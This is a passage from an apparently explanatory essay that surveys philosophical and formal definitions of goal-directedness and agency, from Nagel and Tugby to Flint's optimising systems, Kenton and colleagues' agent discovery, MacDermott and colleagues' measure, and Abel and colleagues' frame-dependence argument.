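Okasha also questions the method behind such conditions. He notes that Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr, who disagreed about nearly everything else about goal-direction, both assumed they already knew which processes were goal-directed and tested their definitions against that list. People haven't always agreed on the list. In a passage that Patrick Suppes quotes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel recalls that before Newton, people thought even falling bodies and rising smoke were goal-directed, because each was moving to its natural place. Nagel conceded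 that it was an open question whether the modern distinction always has an objective basis, and whether the same system might often be classified differently from different perspectives.

Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, compares a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest. He thinks the difference has to do with value. Grubs are good for the woodpecker, but it's hard to see how hanging still is good for a pendulum. This criterion excludes a rolling marble, but it probably excludes a thermostat too, since the warm room benefits only the people in it.

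Okasha does make one point that helps the system view. Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program guides it, and Nagel objected that we can't observe the program when we judge that something has a goal. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is. The same reply can be made to the observer view. Spectators can predict that Kasparov will win without knowing his moves, and that may be how they know he has a goal, even if having a goal consists in something else.

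### Goals that a system never reaches

Suppose Mr. G wants to beat Kasparov but loses every game. If having a goal means reaching it from many starting points, then beating Kasparov isn't his goal. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls this the problem of failure. Rosenblueth and colleagues had earlier described a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, corrects too strongly and swings further each time until it misses the light altogether. They compared it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, who spill a glass of water while bringing it to their mouths. These patients clearly have a goal, even though they fail to reach it.

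Tugby shows that considering what a system *would* do in other circumstances doesn't quite solve the problem. A cat crouching at a mousehole may wait all day for nothing, but it would chase and catch a mouse if one appeared. Suppose, though, that its owner would offer it salmon at the very moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then ignore the mouse, although it had been waiting for one. It would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it isn't crouching there for cream. One could add that the cat would catch the mouse unless something got in the way, but nobody can list everything that might get in the way, and without a list the claim is trivially true.

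Philosophers had run into the same problem with dispositions, such as being fragile or soluble. Tugby recounts C. B. Martin's example of a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power the instant anything touches it. The wire is live until someone touches it, but no current would flow if they did. Some philosophers concluded that a disposition is a real property that explains what a thing would do and can't be reduced to a list of what it would do.

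Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a disposition of this kind. The systems that have it are complex, and they can exercise it from different starting points and find ways around obstacles. On this view, Mr. G can have the goal of winning without ever winning, just as a sugar lump is soluble even if it never gets wet. In his book *Teleology*, from the same year, Tugby describes his reader as a goal-directed system and says that his thermostats and snake plants arguably are too.

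This is the plainest form of the system view, since a thing has its dispositions whether or not anyone is watching. It handles failure better than Nagel's account, but it doesn't settle whether the marble is goal-directed. Tugby accepts that goal-directedness may come in degrees, and that if the threshold is low, most or even all dispositions might count as goal-directed. He also isn't sure that the account can cover impossible goals, such as forcing a win at tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent.

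### Bottle caps and livers

Some AI researchers want a version of the system view that they could apply by inspecting a program. Filan, in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, worries that engineers could train a program that pursues its own goals without realising it. A definition based on what people can't predict mechanically doesn't help someone who can calculate the program's behaviour from its source code.

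Under one alternative definition, a system optimises something if there is much more of it than there would be if the system were absent or behaving randomly. Filan tests this on the cap of a water bottle. Without the cap, the water would evaporate or spill, so the definition implies that the cap is optimising for water in the bottle. Filan thinks this is wrong, because the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose.

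Filan admits that the cap example doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who could answer that "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description of the cap than any goal. He therefore adds a second example, his liver, which is too complicated to be described so simply. If his liver stopped working, he would die and earn no money, so his bank balance is much higher than it would otherwise be, but nobody would say that his liver has the goal of making him rich.

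In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that the definition also leaves out some real optimisers. He adapts a type of thought experiment about moral responsibility in which a person chooses to do something that would have happened anyway. Similarly, if a house has a spare thermostat that takes over whenever the main one fails, removing the main thermostat makes no difference to the temperature, even though the main thermostat was controlling it.

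One commenter on the bottle-cap essay argued that optimisers exist only in the minds of people who don't know how a thing works. The commenter's example was bubbles in boiling water, which grow, split, merge and vanish at the surface, much as bacteria do, but we know that they're only vapour and feel nothing when they go. Filan answered that he could build a machine to run a standard algorithm for choosing among uncertain options and understand it down to the physics, and it would still seem to him to be optimising. He later said that, in his view, agency is "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". He also said that, as far as he knew, nobody had found a definition that would let people identify agency from the mechanism.

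### Basins and targets

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimisation by the behaviour of the whole system, without singling out a part that does the optimising. An *optimising system* tends to move from any of a wide range of configurations (the *basin of attraction*) to a much smaller *target set*, even if something disturbs it on the way.

Flint's simplest example is a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1, adjusts it to 1.004, and keeps adjusting it to reduce the error. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the next adjustment brings it down to about 2.92, and the program still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. A first guess of −1 leads to −1.414, whose square is also two, so Flint's claim that the first guess can be any number isn't true of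 the program he prints. His basin therefore has an edge at zero, which fits his general point that every basin has a limit.

A building site with workers, materials and a blueprint is also an optimising system, because if someone removes a wall overnight, the workers put it back. A satellite isn't an optimising system, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. Billiard balls in motion aren't either, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

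A bottle cap does not make a bottle of water an optimising system, because the water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin of attraction. If a molecule escapes, nothing brings it back. Flint declines to say whether the liver is an optimiser. A person earning money in an economy forms an optimising system, and the liver is a necessary part of it, but he thinks asking which part does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

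Flint's definition also excludes coin tosses. The share of heads returns towards a half after any disturbance, but nearly every long sequence has about half heads, so the target set is almost as large as the basin. Flint excludes the universe as a whole for the same reason, since it is drifting towards disorder and nearly all its possible configurations are disordered.

Flint accepts, however, that a ball in a valley does count as goal-directed, though he calls it a weak case. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball stops behind it, whereas a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay made a related point: gravity doesn't move water slightly uphill so that it can flow much further down later, whereas Kasparov will give up his queen if that leads to checkmate. For Flint, the ball, the robot and everything in between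 differ only in how many kinds of disturbance they can overcome.

Flint also considers whether a very small change can give a system a new target. Altering a few of the robot's memory cells can make it take the ball somewhere else, but changing where the ball settles by itself would require reshaping the valley. A thermostat is like the robot, because turning the dial is enough. Ease of retargeting seems to capture the intuitive difference between balls and thermostats better than robustness does, though Flint treats it as one way optimising systems vary, not as a requirement.

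*Defining optimization* suggests that people are reluctant to count the ball because their interest in optimisation comes from its being unusual, surprising or impressive. It therefore calls cases like the ball "boring optimization". If that is the only objection to counting the ball, it concerns the observers and is not a reason to exclude the ball on the system view.

A commenter on Flint's essay pointed out that he gives no rule for how much smaller than the basin the target set has to be. Another objected that his definition requires a process that takes time. A program that finds the lowest point of a curve in one step by solving an equation seems to be optimising, but it has no series of guesses that someone could disturb. Flint replied that most practical methods involve repeated improvement when one looks closely. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection for methods that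 involve no repeated improvement.

### If the actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (the rule by which they choose actions) if their actions affected the world differently. This definition clearly excludes the ball. It also excludes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow as well as any plug could, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

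The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.3.

The experimenters then change the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. It starts choosing left. They could also put the cheese back and make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the opposite way to the one it chose three times in four. It should again choose left, because that is now the best way to end up on the right. A clockwork mouse that always turned right would have done just as well in the original setup, but it wouldn't have adapted to either change.

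Further experiments can show what the mouse wants. If the experimenters stop its position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse no longer responds to changes in the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a procedure of this kind correctly identifies all the decisions and goals in a system. One assumption is that agents always choose the best available policy, which even Kasparov doesn't do. Another is that the agent can find out about each change.

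The thermostat fails this test. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder. It responds to changes in the weather but not to changes in the effects of its own actions. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the altered heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say the same about most AI systems trained by trial and error, whose policies stop changing when training ends.

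By this reasoning, a chess engine with the rules written into it isn't an agent on its own either. If the organisers announced that the player who got checkmated would win, Kasparov would change his play at once, but the engine would play as before until a programmer rewrote it. The chess argument treats Kasparov and the engine alike. Someone who finds it obvious that the engine is trying to win will think Kenton and colleagues require too much of an agent.

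Here is how each test applies to a ball in a bowl, a thermostat and a human chess champion.

| Test for a goal | Ball | Thermostat | Champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude odds for each step aren't enough to derive the end | Fails | Passes for the householder, fails for the engineer | Passes for a weak spectator |
| Rosenblueth and colleagues: active behaviour guided by feedback | Fails, because it is passive | Passes if the furnace counts as part of it | Passes |
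| Nagel: plasticity, persistence and independent parts | Fails on independence only | Passes | Passes |
| Tugby: a disposition to reach an end by varied routes despite obstacles | Depends on the threshold | Arguably passes | Passes |
| Flint: a wide basin and a small target set | Passes weakly | Passes, with the house included | Passes, with the board and opponent included |
| Kenton and colleagues: adapts if its actions have different effects | Fails | Fails alone, passes with its designers | Passes if told of the change |

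### Where the system ends

Several of these results depend on what counts as part of the system, and Samengo argues that this is unavoidable. A goal-directed system is supposed to reach the same end from many starting states. But the laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the present fixes the past as well as the future. Two different starting states can therefore never lead to exactly the same final state.

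The car described earlier could start from any of 1,024 places and always arrives at the same one. Its final position no longer contains the 10 bits needed to identify where it started. Those bits must have gone elsewhere, such as into the fuel left in the tank, the warmth of the road and the driver's memory. An observer who included all of this would find 1,024 different final states, one for each starting point, and would see no convergence. The car seems to head for a single end only when the observer leaves out the places where the information went. Samengo compares observers to tailors who cut agents out of the world, and concludes that goal-directed behaviour exists only from the observer's point of view.

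The argument applies to Flint's optimising systems too, although he wants them to be physically closed. Many exact states of the building site count as a finished house, because the blueprint doesn't include the position of each air molecule. His target sets are small only in a description that omits such details. Kenton and colleagues likewise accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables are in the model.

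Samengo's conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. An observer has to choose a boundary but can't choose what happens inside it, so drawing a line around a satellite doesn't make it return to its old orbit after a push. Samengo also says that the boundary has to be carefully tailored. To keep working, Samengo adds, a goal-directed system must take in ordered supplies such as fuel and get rid of disordered waste such as heat. Anyone can measure whether a car does this. The ball in the bowl also loses the information about where it started, as heat from friction, but only once, and then it lies still until someone lifts it back to the rim.

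## How do formal definitions include the observer?

Under Yudkowsky's test, an observer ascribes a goal when doing so shortens the description of what happens, but he didn't say how to encode a goal or which mechanical explanations to compare it with. Later researchers have written definitions precise enough to run on a computer or to prove theorems about, and most of these definitions start from Dennett's intentional stance. Each definition specifies every input to the calculation, so we can check which inputs describe the system and which the observer has to supply.

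### Comparing a goal with a rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of the same behaviour. A *device* follows a rule that turns what it senses into actions, while an *agent* chooses actions that serve a goal. The observer needs a record of what the system sensed and did, a list of possible rules, a list of possible goals, and a weight for each item that says how plausible it was beforehand. The observer also needs a model of the surroundings, in order to work out which actions would serve each goal. The output is the probability that the system is an agent:

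P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / (P(record | agent) + P(record | device)).

This is Bayes' rule for an observer who first gives the two explanations equal probability. P(record | agent) is the weighted average of the record's probability under each goal on the list. P(record | device) is the same average over the rules.

Suppose a toy robot starts ten times at the foot of a T-shaped corridor, with its charger at the end of one arm, and turns towards the charger every time. The observer initially considers it equally likely that the robot is an agent that wants the charger or a device that turns at random. The observer thinks an agent would turn towards the charger with probability 0.9 and a random device with probability 0.5. Each turn towards the charger therefore multiplies the odds in favour of an agent by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Ten turns multiply the odds by 1.8 to the power of ten,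 or about 357, so the observer now gives the agent explanation a probability of 0.997.

But if the charger was in the left arm every time, a device that turns left with probability 0.9 fits the record as well as the goal does, so the ten turns don't change the odds between the two explanations. The observer can test them by moving the charger to the right arm. A right turn is now nine times as likely if the system has the goal than if it is the device, and a left turn favours the device by the same factor. Three right turns in a row would multiply the odds in favour of the goal by 729.

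Even then, the robot might be following the rule "turn towards the charger when you see it". That rule is about as simple as the goal of reaching the charger, so the record gives little reason to prefer either description. Orseau and colleagues say the same of the thermostat, which they place "on the knife edge". One can describe it as a device that starts heating below a set temperature or as an agent that keeps the room close to that temperature, and neither description is much shorter. A falling stone is easier to classify, because Newton's laws predict the curve of its path and a desire to reach the ground doesn't explain it. The network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program for the board game go, is at the other extreme. It plays well even when it only reacts to the board without searching ahead, but a mechanical description of it is a very long list of numbers, while "it wants to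 win" is short.

Orseau and colleagues average over every possible error rate instead of fixing the agent's reliability at 0.9, because the observer doesn't know in advance how competent the agent is. The average probability of ten correct turns is then 1/11, compared with 1/1,024 for random turning. This weakens the evidence in the first example, giving odds of about 93 to 1 instead of 357 to 1.

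### Six paths across a grid

Orseau and colleagues tried their definition on a triangle that moves one square at a time around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They steered the triangle themselves, along any path they liked. Their devices chose each move based on the previous move and what was in the square ahead. With 24 combinations of these facts and four possible moves, there are about 280 trillion possible rules for choosing a move, before allowing for errors. Their agents had only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

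The table gives the number of bits needed to record five of the paths under each explanation. The explanation that needs fewer bits is better, and each bit of difference doubles the odds in its favour.

| Path | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 |
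| Towards one balloon, then towards another | 93.0 | 132.9 with one goal, 43.7 if goals can change |
| 100 random steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The inefficient path to the blue balloon gives stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect path to the magenta one, saving 16.6 bits rather than 9.9. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is so hard to reach that getting there at all makes up for the wasted steps. On a sixth path, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the calculation favoured a device. The researchers admit that one may be tempted to say this triangle wants to avoid walls, but they think it seems less like an agent once one knows the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right", which is much the same as what Turing had said about intelligence.

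Neither explanation fits the random path well. Recording a choice among four equally likely moves takes two bits, so listing 100 moves takes 200 bits, fewer than either explanation requires. But the definition allows only these two explanations, and it gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device.

For the path that changes direction, the better explanation depends on what the observer assumes about goals. If the observer assumes that an agent keeps one goal throughout, the device explanation is better by about 40 bits, or odds of roughly a trillion to one. If the observer allows for changes of goal, the agent explanation is better by about 49 bits, even though the triangle's moves are the same. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the question of whether something is an agent "observer-relative", because the answer depends on what the observer already knows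 and how efficiently they can apply each explanation. As with Yudkowsky's test, however, observers who start from the same lists and weights get the same answer.

### How much better than chance?

A long enough record will push that probability close to 0 or 1 even if one explanation is only slightly better than the other. The probability therefore measures how sure the observer should be rather than how goal-directed the system is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's choices.

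The observer supplies a model of which choices lead to which results, and a utility function to test. The other input is the system's policy, or a sample of its choices. From the utility function the observer constructs a family of imaginary systems that try to maximise it with varying success. When there is one decision to make, each of them chooses an option with a probability proportional to

e^(β × expected utility of the option).

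The number β says how reliably the imaginary system picks better options. At zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more often. MacDermott and colleagues use this formula because, for any given level of success, it describes the most random way of achieving it. It therefore assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. The measure takes whichever β fits the real choices best:

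score = the highest value, over all β, of the average of log₂(probability of the choice made) − log₂(1 / number of options).

If there are several decisions, the scores for each are added together, using the same β throughout.

Suppose that cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes to the correct side nine times in ten. Someone guessing the mouse's choice at random gives each side a probability of 1/2, so every choice carries one bit of surprise. The best-fitting maximiser goes to the cheese with probability 0.9. Under its predictions, a correct choice carries 0.15 bits of surprise and a wrong one carries 3.32, for an average of 0.47. The mouse's score is 1 minus 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that finds it eight times in ten scores 0.28.

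A mouse that always goes left scores zero because the cheese is on the left only half the time, so assuming that the mouse wants cheese doesn't help predict its choices. If the cheese were always on the left, the same mouse would score one bit, which is the same problem as with the left-turning robot.

A mouse that goes *away* from the cheese nine times in ten also scores 0.53, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues think this is reasonable, since consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They mention that one could put a minus sign in front of the score for systems that do worse than chance. Allowing negative β means the measure also covers the person who is trying to lose to Kasparov, provided the observer can work out which moves lose.

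The measure also avoids the problem of scale in the measures of optimisation. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, because the best-fitting β halves. The score is always zero for a result that the system's choices can't affect.

### Searching for the goal

An observer who doesn't know a system's goal can try many utility functions and keep the one with the highest score. In the mouse example, an observer interested only in the cheese has three to try: the mouse likes it, dislikes it or doesn't care. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a small neural network, which they train to predict the system's choices as well as possible. Training may miss the best function, so the result is only a lower bound on the highest score.

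They also prove a result about distant goals. Suppose a driver's choices this morning can affect whether a passenger catches a flight only through where the car is at noon. If the observer considers every possible utility function over each of these outcomes, the driver must score at least as high for the car's position at noon as for the passenger catching the flight. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal without following events to their end.

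Their experiments used a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between them, and a wind sometimes blows the agent one square further up than it intended. The programmed reward was 10 for the goal square, minus 10 for the cliff and minus 1 everywhere else. (The scores below use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.)

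MacDermott and colleagues first mixed random moves into a good policy. As the share of random moves rose from 10% to 90%, the score for the programmed reward fell from 2.4 to almost zero, and the score for the best goal their network could find fell from 26.1 to 0.09. With 10% random moves, the goal the network found predicted the agent's moves far better than the programmed reward did.

Next they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to two, three and then four, with an optimal policy each time. For the programmed reward, the scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. They expected the scores to fall, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system was trying, though the last score rose slightly. But the scores for the best goal found by searching stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal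 covering only those squares predicted its moves better than the programmed one did.

Two observers can therefore give the same policy very different scores if one tests only the official goal and the other searches for alternatives. The observer also decides which results the utility function may refer to, a choice that Rajcic and Søgaard, among others, have criticised. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures the evidence that certain variables provide, and that a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal.

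### Which goals and beliefs fit a system?

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, don't compare predictions at all. They ask which goals and beliefs someone could ascribe to a system without contradiction. Their input is the system's complete policy, covering what it would do after any sequence of inputs. An ascription consists of an imagined environment, E, in which an event called "success" may happen at any step. The environment stands for what the system believes, and success stands for what it wants. The ascription is permissible if the policy is the best possible one for that environment:

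P(success at least once | the policy, E) ≥ P(success at least once | any other policy, E).

The output is the set of all permissible ascriptions, which is usually large. The robot that always turns left might want to reach its charger and believe that it is on the left, or want to avoid the charger and believe that it is on the right. Both ascriptions are permissible because the imagined environment doesn't have to resemble the real one.

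Every system trivially has at least one permissible ascription, because if success is impossible whatever the system does, every policy counts as the best. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) also prove, in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, that for any system that always responds in the same way to the same history, there is an environment in which its policy is the only best one. In that environment, a single departure from what the system actually does makes success impossible. We could then say that the left-turning robot turns left because it believes that one right turn would do this, and we could explain a clock's behaviour in the same way.

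Every predictable machine's behaviour is the best way to pursue some goal, so checking for such a goal cannot pick out agents. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to *Agents and Devices*, which McGregor had also worked on. The earlier definition can survive the challenge because it gives weights to goals, and can treat the robot's supposed goal of avoiding right turns as very implausible. But the distinction between agents and devices then depends on those weights, which the observer supplies.

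The framework has no such weights. McGregor and colleagues admit that it provides no way to decide which permissible ascription is better or more natural, and that it leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance works much better for some systems than for others. They suspect that the answer involves limits on memory and computation. For example, a driver with no memory who must take the second of two identical exits can't do so by any fixed rule, because "always exit" takes the first and "never exit" misses both. The driver's best option is to toss a coin at each exit, which works one time in four. Among drivers with no memory, then, random behaviour can be the only optimal way to pursue a goal, which is never the case among systems without limits.

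### Why the ascriptions multiply

Goals and beliefs can compensate for each other, as they do for the robot and its charger. An observer who already knows the goal can learn a good deal about the beliefs from behaviour. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes an agent that wants to cure a patient and must choose between two treatments. A hidden condition determines which one works. The experimenter changes how likely the condition is and watches for the point where the agent switches treatments. Since the agent should be indifferent at that point, the experimenter can work out how effective the agent believes the treatments are. This doesn't work if the experimenter doesn't know the goal, because, Levine says, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world.

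McGregor and colleagues found another source of variety in how beliefs change over time. Suppose a robot has to get a message through at least once. Its first attempt succeeds nine times in ten, but the robot never finds out whether it did. Pressing button A would send the message again if the attempt succeeded, but only button B would send it if the attempt failed. The robot should press B, since A can only repeat a success.

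One observer could update the robot's beliefs as if success had not yet happened, and say the robot believes its first attempt failed, although the chance of failure was only one in ten. Another could use Bayes' rule in the ordinary way and say the robot thinks its first attempt probably succeeded. This observer would ascribe a goal that the robot can achieve only once, so that a second success has no value to it. McGregor and colleagues prove that both ways of updating beliefs are always available if the original policy was the best possible.

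McGregor and colleagues say that these ascriptions can be "of very different character". In the older theorems that Demski discussed, by contrast, the utility functions that fit an agent's choices are closely related to each other.

### Reading beliefs from a machine's states

McGregor and colleagues consider only what a system does. Biehl and Virgo's earlier paper, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), also considers the system's internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which someone must choose actions to earn rewards without seeing the whole situation. Biehl and Virgo start with a machine and assume they know all its internal states, its outputs and its rules for changing state. They then look for an *interpretation map*, which assigns each internal state a set of probabilities about some hidden situation.

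The map has to satisfy two conditions. When an input moves the machine from one state to another, the probabilities the map assigns to the new state must be those that Bayes' rule gives from the old state's probabilities and the input. In every state, the machine must produce the output that is best for earning rewards, given the probabilities assigned to that state.

The example uses numbers from a decision problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1. Under the map, this is the probability that a hidden thing is in the first of two conditions. The machine outputs 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise, so if it starts at 0.5, it outputs 2. If it then receives input 1, the number becomes 0.648. If it receives input 2 instead, the number becomes 0.12, and a second input 2 lowers it to about 0.105, so the machine switches to output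 1.

The values 0.648 and 0.12 are exactly the probabilities that someone would reach by Bayes' rule if they started at 0.5 and had the right model of how the hidden thing changes and affects the inputs. An engineer could also treat all this as arithmetic, without the Bayesian interpretation. That interpretation would have failed if the machine's rules had given 0.7 instead of 0.648.

Biehl and Virgo require the interpretation to be consistent but not correct, so the hidden state doesn't have to exist. The machine also never receives the rewards. Even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as believing that its actions affect the world.

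This approach is unusual in that goals don't disappear for an observer who can predict everything. Biehl and Virgo assume that the observer already knows how the machine works, and the goal has to be consistent with that knowledge but doesn't have to improve on it. A Martian who knew every state of the machine could therefore still interpret it as having beliefs and goals. The machine determines which interpretations are permissible, which fits the system view, but it doesn't determine which of them to use.

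### Charging for computation

One way to rule out contrived goals is to count the bits an observer needs to specify them. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, proposed comparing the complexity of the behaviour with the complexity of the goal. Simple behaviour isn't enough, because a machine that always presses the same button behaves as simply as possible, and nobody would say that it is pursuing a goal. Her definition comes from algorithmic information theory and equates complexity with the length of the shortest program, as Altair's measure does.

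The input is a policy. One looks for a utility function and a set of beliefs that are simple to state but hard to satisfy as well as this policy does. In outline, the policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* bits if, for some choice of goal and beliefs, every policy that does at least as well by them satisfies

cost of that policy ≥ cost of the goal + cost of the beliefs + *g*.

The left-turning robot scores almost zero under this definition because its rule is so short that no combination of a goal and beliefs would be shorter. A thermostat also scores about zero, because "heat when it is below 20" takes no longer to state than "keep the room near 20". An elaborate clockwork toy might have a long program, but a goal specifying exactly those movements would be just as long.

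A difficulty arises if computation is unlimited. "Find the best policy for this goal and these beliefs" is itself a description of a policy, and it is only slightly longer than the description of the goal and beliefs. Suppose the rules of chess and the aim of checkmate take 5,000 bits to state, and the instruction "search every possible continuation and choose the best" takes another 500. The resulting 5,500-bit program plays perfectly, though it would take far longer than the age of the universe to choose its first move. Because this program exists, no chess player can score more than about 500 bits.

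Kosoy originally solved this by counting a program's computing time as well as its length. Suppose the smallest program that can match Kasparov using a few minutes per move is a million bits long. If slower programs don't count, his score rises from at most 500 bits to about 995,000. She later found that a version without limits on computation can also work, but only if the beliefs are too complicated for any program to calculate exactly. That version doesn't help with chess, because a program could in principle find the best move by exhaustive search.

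Orseau and colleagues had run into the same difficulty. If explanations are weighted only by program length, anyone can turn an agent into a device by adding an *interpreter*, a program of fixed length that works out which actions serve a goal. The agent explanation can therefore be shorter than the device explanation by at most the length of the interpreter. They considered penalising devices for computing time, but then everything might look like an agent, because their agents' planning time is not counted. They suggested compensating by counting two bits instead of one for each bit of the goal's description.

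Kosoy's definition includes the observer through its limit on computation. Kasparov's score for goal-directedness is close to zero for Nozick's Martians, who can search through every chess game in an instant, but very high for anyone with an ordinary computer. This fits the relational view well. However, someone who holds the system view could base the limit on the computation available to the system itself, such as a few minutes of thought by one human brain. The score would then be the same for every observer, although it would still depend on the programming language chosen to measure program length.

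### Can the chess spectator use these definitions?

The first two definitions score predictions of single choices, which the observer makes by working out which choices are good. They therefore don't fit the spectator in the chess argument, who can't tell which moves will help Kasparov win. Orseau and colleagues had to solve their grid for each of the four balloons before assigning probabilities to a path. MacDermott and colleagues value each possible move by working backwards from the end of a task, which they note may take too much computation in large problems.

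The spectator could try using her own opinion of which moves are good. Suppose every position has three sensible moves, and her favourite matches Mr. G's choice 60% of the time but Kasparov's only 50% of the time, because Kasparov sees more than she does. By the 2024 formula, 40 of Mr. G's moves score about 8.6 bits and 40 of Kasparov's about 3.4. She would conclude that the stronger player is less goal-directed, because the formula counts each brilliant move she doesn't understand as a mistake.

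With a chess engine to evaluate the moves, she would probably get the right answer, but she would no longer be a weak observer. These definitions suit an observer who understands the task better than the system does, as an experimenter understands a maze better than the mouse in it. Demski's complaint that theorists neglect cases where the system understands more than the observer applies here too.

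Kasparov raises a different problem for the definitions based on consistency, which require a system to act perfectly on its supposed beliefs. He occasionally makes mistakes, and after one losing blunder, an observer can no longer say that he wants to win and knows everything that follows from the rules of chess. McGregor and colleagues could choose to compare him only with players who have the same limits on memory and time, but someone would have to specify those limits exactly. The spectator would also need to know his entire policy, even though she can't predict his next move.

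Kosoy's definition is closer to the chess argument because it gives a high score to behaviour that has a simple aim but is hard to match. Kasparov's play fits that description whether or not the spectator can predict his moves. Nobody, including the spectator, can calculate his score, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Altair's measure.

A simpler repair is to apply Bayes' rule to the result of the game and ignore the moves. The spectator gives Kasparov at least a 98% chance of winning. In the earlier example with ten critical choices, a player that draws its moves from her forecast would keep its win only once in about 59,000 games. A single win for Kasparov would then favour, by about 58,000 to 1, the hypothesis that he is trying to win, and she wouldn't have to understand any of his moves. She would still have to choose the player to compare him with, and Yudkowsky's measure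 also left this choice of baseline to the observer.

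## Does every attribution of a goal depend on a choice by the describer?

Every formal definition of goal-directedness requires the observer to choose something, such as a list of possible goals, a set of variables or a limit on computation. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no definition could avoid such choices. They call the choices a *reference frame*, the term physicists use for the standpoint from which they measure motion, and claim that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to one.

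Abel and colleagues start from a definition of agency with four conditions, taken largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. The system must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have goals or norms, and adapt its actions in light of those goals. They argue that no one can check any of these conditions without first making a choice.

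### Four choices

To illustrate the boundary, they use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick. Someone feeling their way across a dark room uses the stick almost as part of the arm, but someone carrying it home for firewood doesn't. Similarly, an observer could count a computer program's random number generator and its whole neural network as part of the agent, or only the last few layers of the network. Which policy is best can depend on that choice.

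Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't acting, because the energy came from the ball and its operator. Chris Leong, in a comment on jbkjr's essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), gave the less obvious case of a metal ball that seems to be an agent because a magnet is controlling it. If an observer's model leaves out the magnet, the ball appears to steer itself. Abel and colleagues rely here on Kenton and colleagues, who admit that their own results depend on the choice of variables.

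Calling a system adaptive also requires a standard. A robot that always turns left at a red sign and right at a green one is adaptive if a change in output is enough, but not if its rule must change. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who thought in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, and that the useful question is what that something is.

The condition about goals matters most here. Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. A householder who turns the dial to 17 will say that the thermostat isn't doing its job, but it succeeds if its goal is a room at 20 degrees. A rock could have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock, which it always does. Dismissing these goals as meaningless requires a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Dennett's principle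 was usefulness, and he used it to rule out the lectern. Abel and colleagues would count that principle as part of the frame.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical and not a formal proof, and they leave a precise definition of a reference frame to later work. Some of their claims about the separate conditions are also modest. For the source of action, for instance, they claim only that two plausible sets of variables give opposite answers in some cases. Other systems, perhaps including human chess champions, could still count as agents in every plausible frame.

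### Rewards that fit any behaviour

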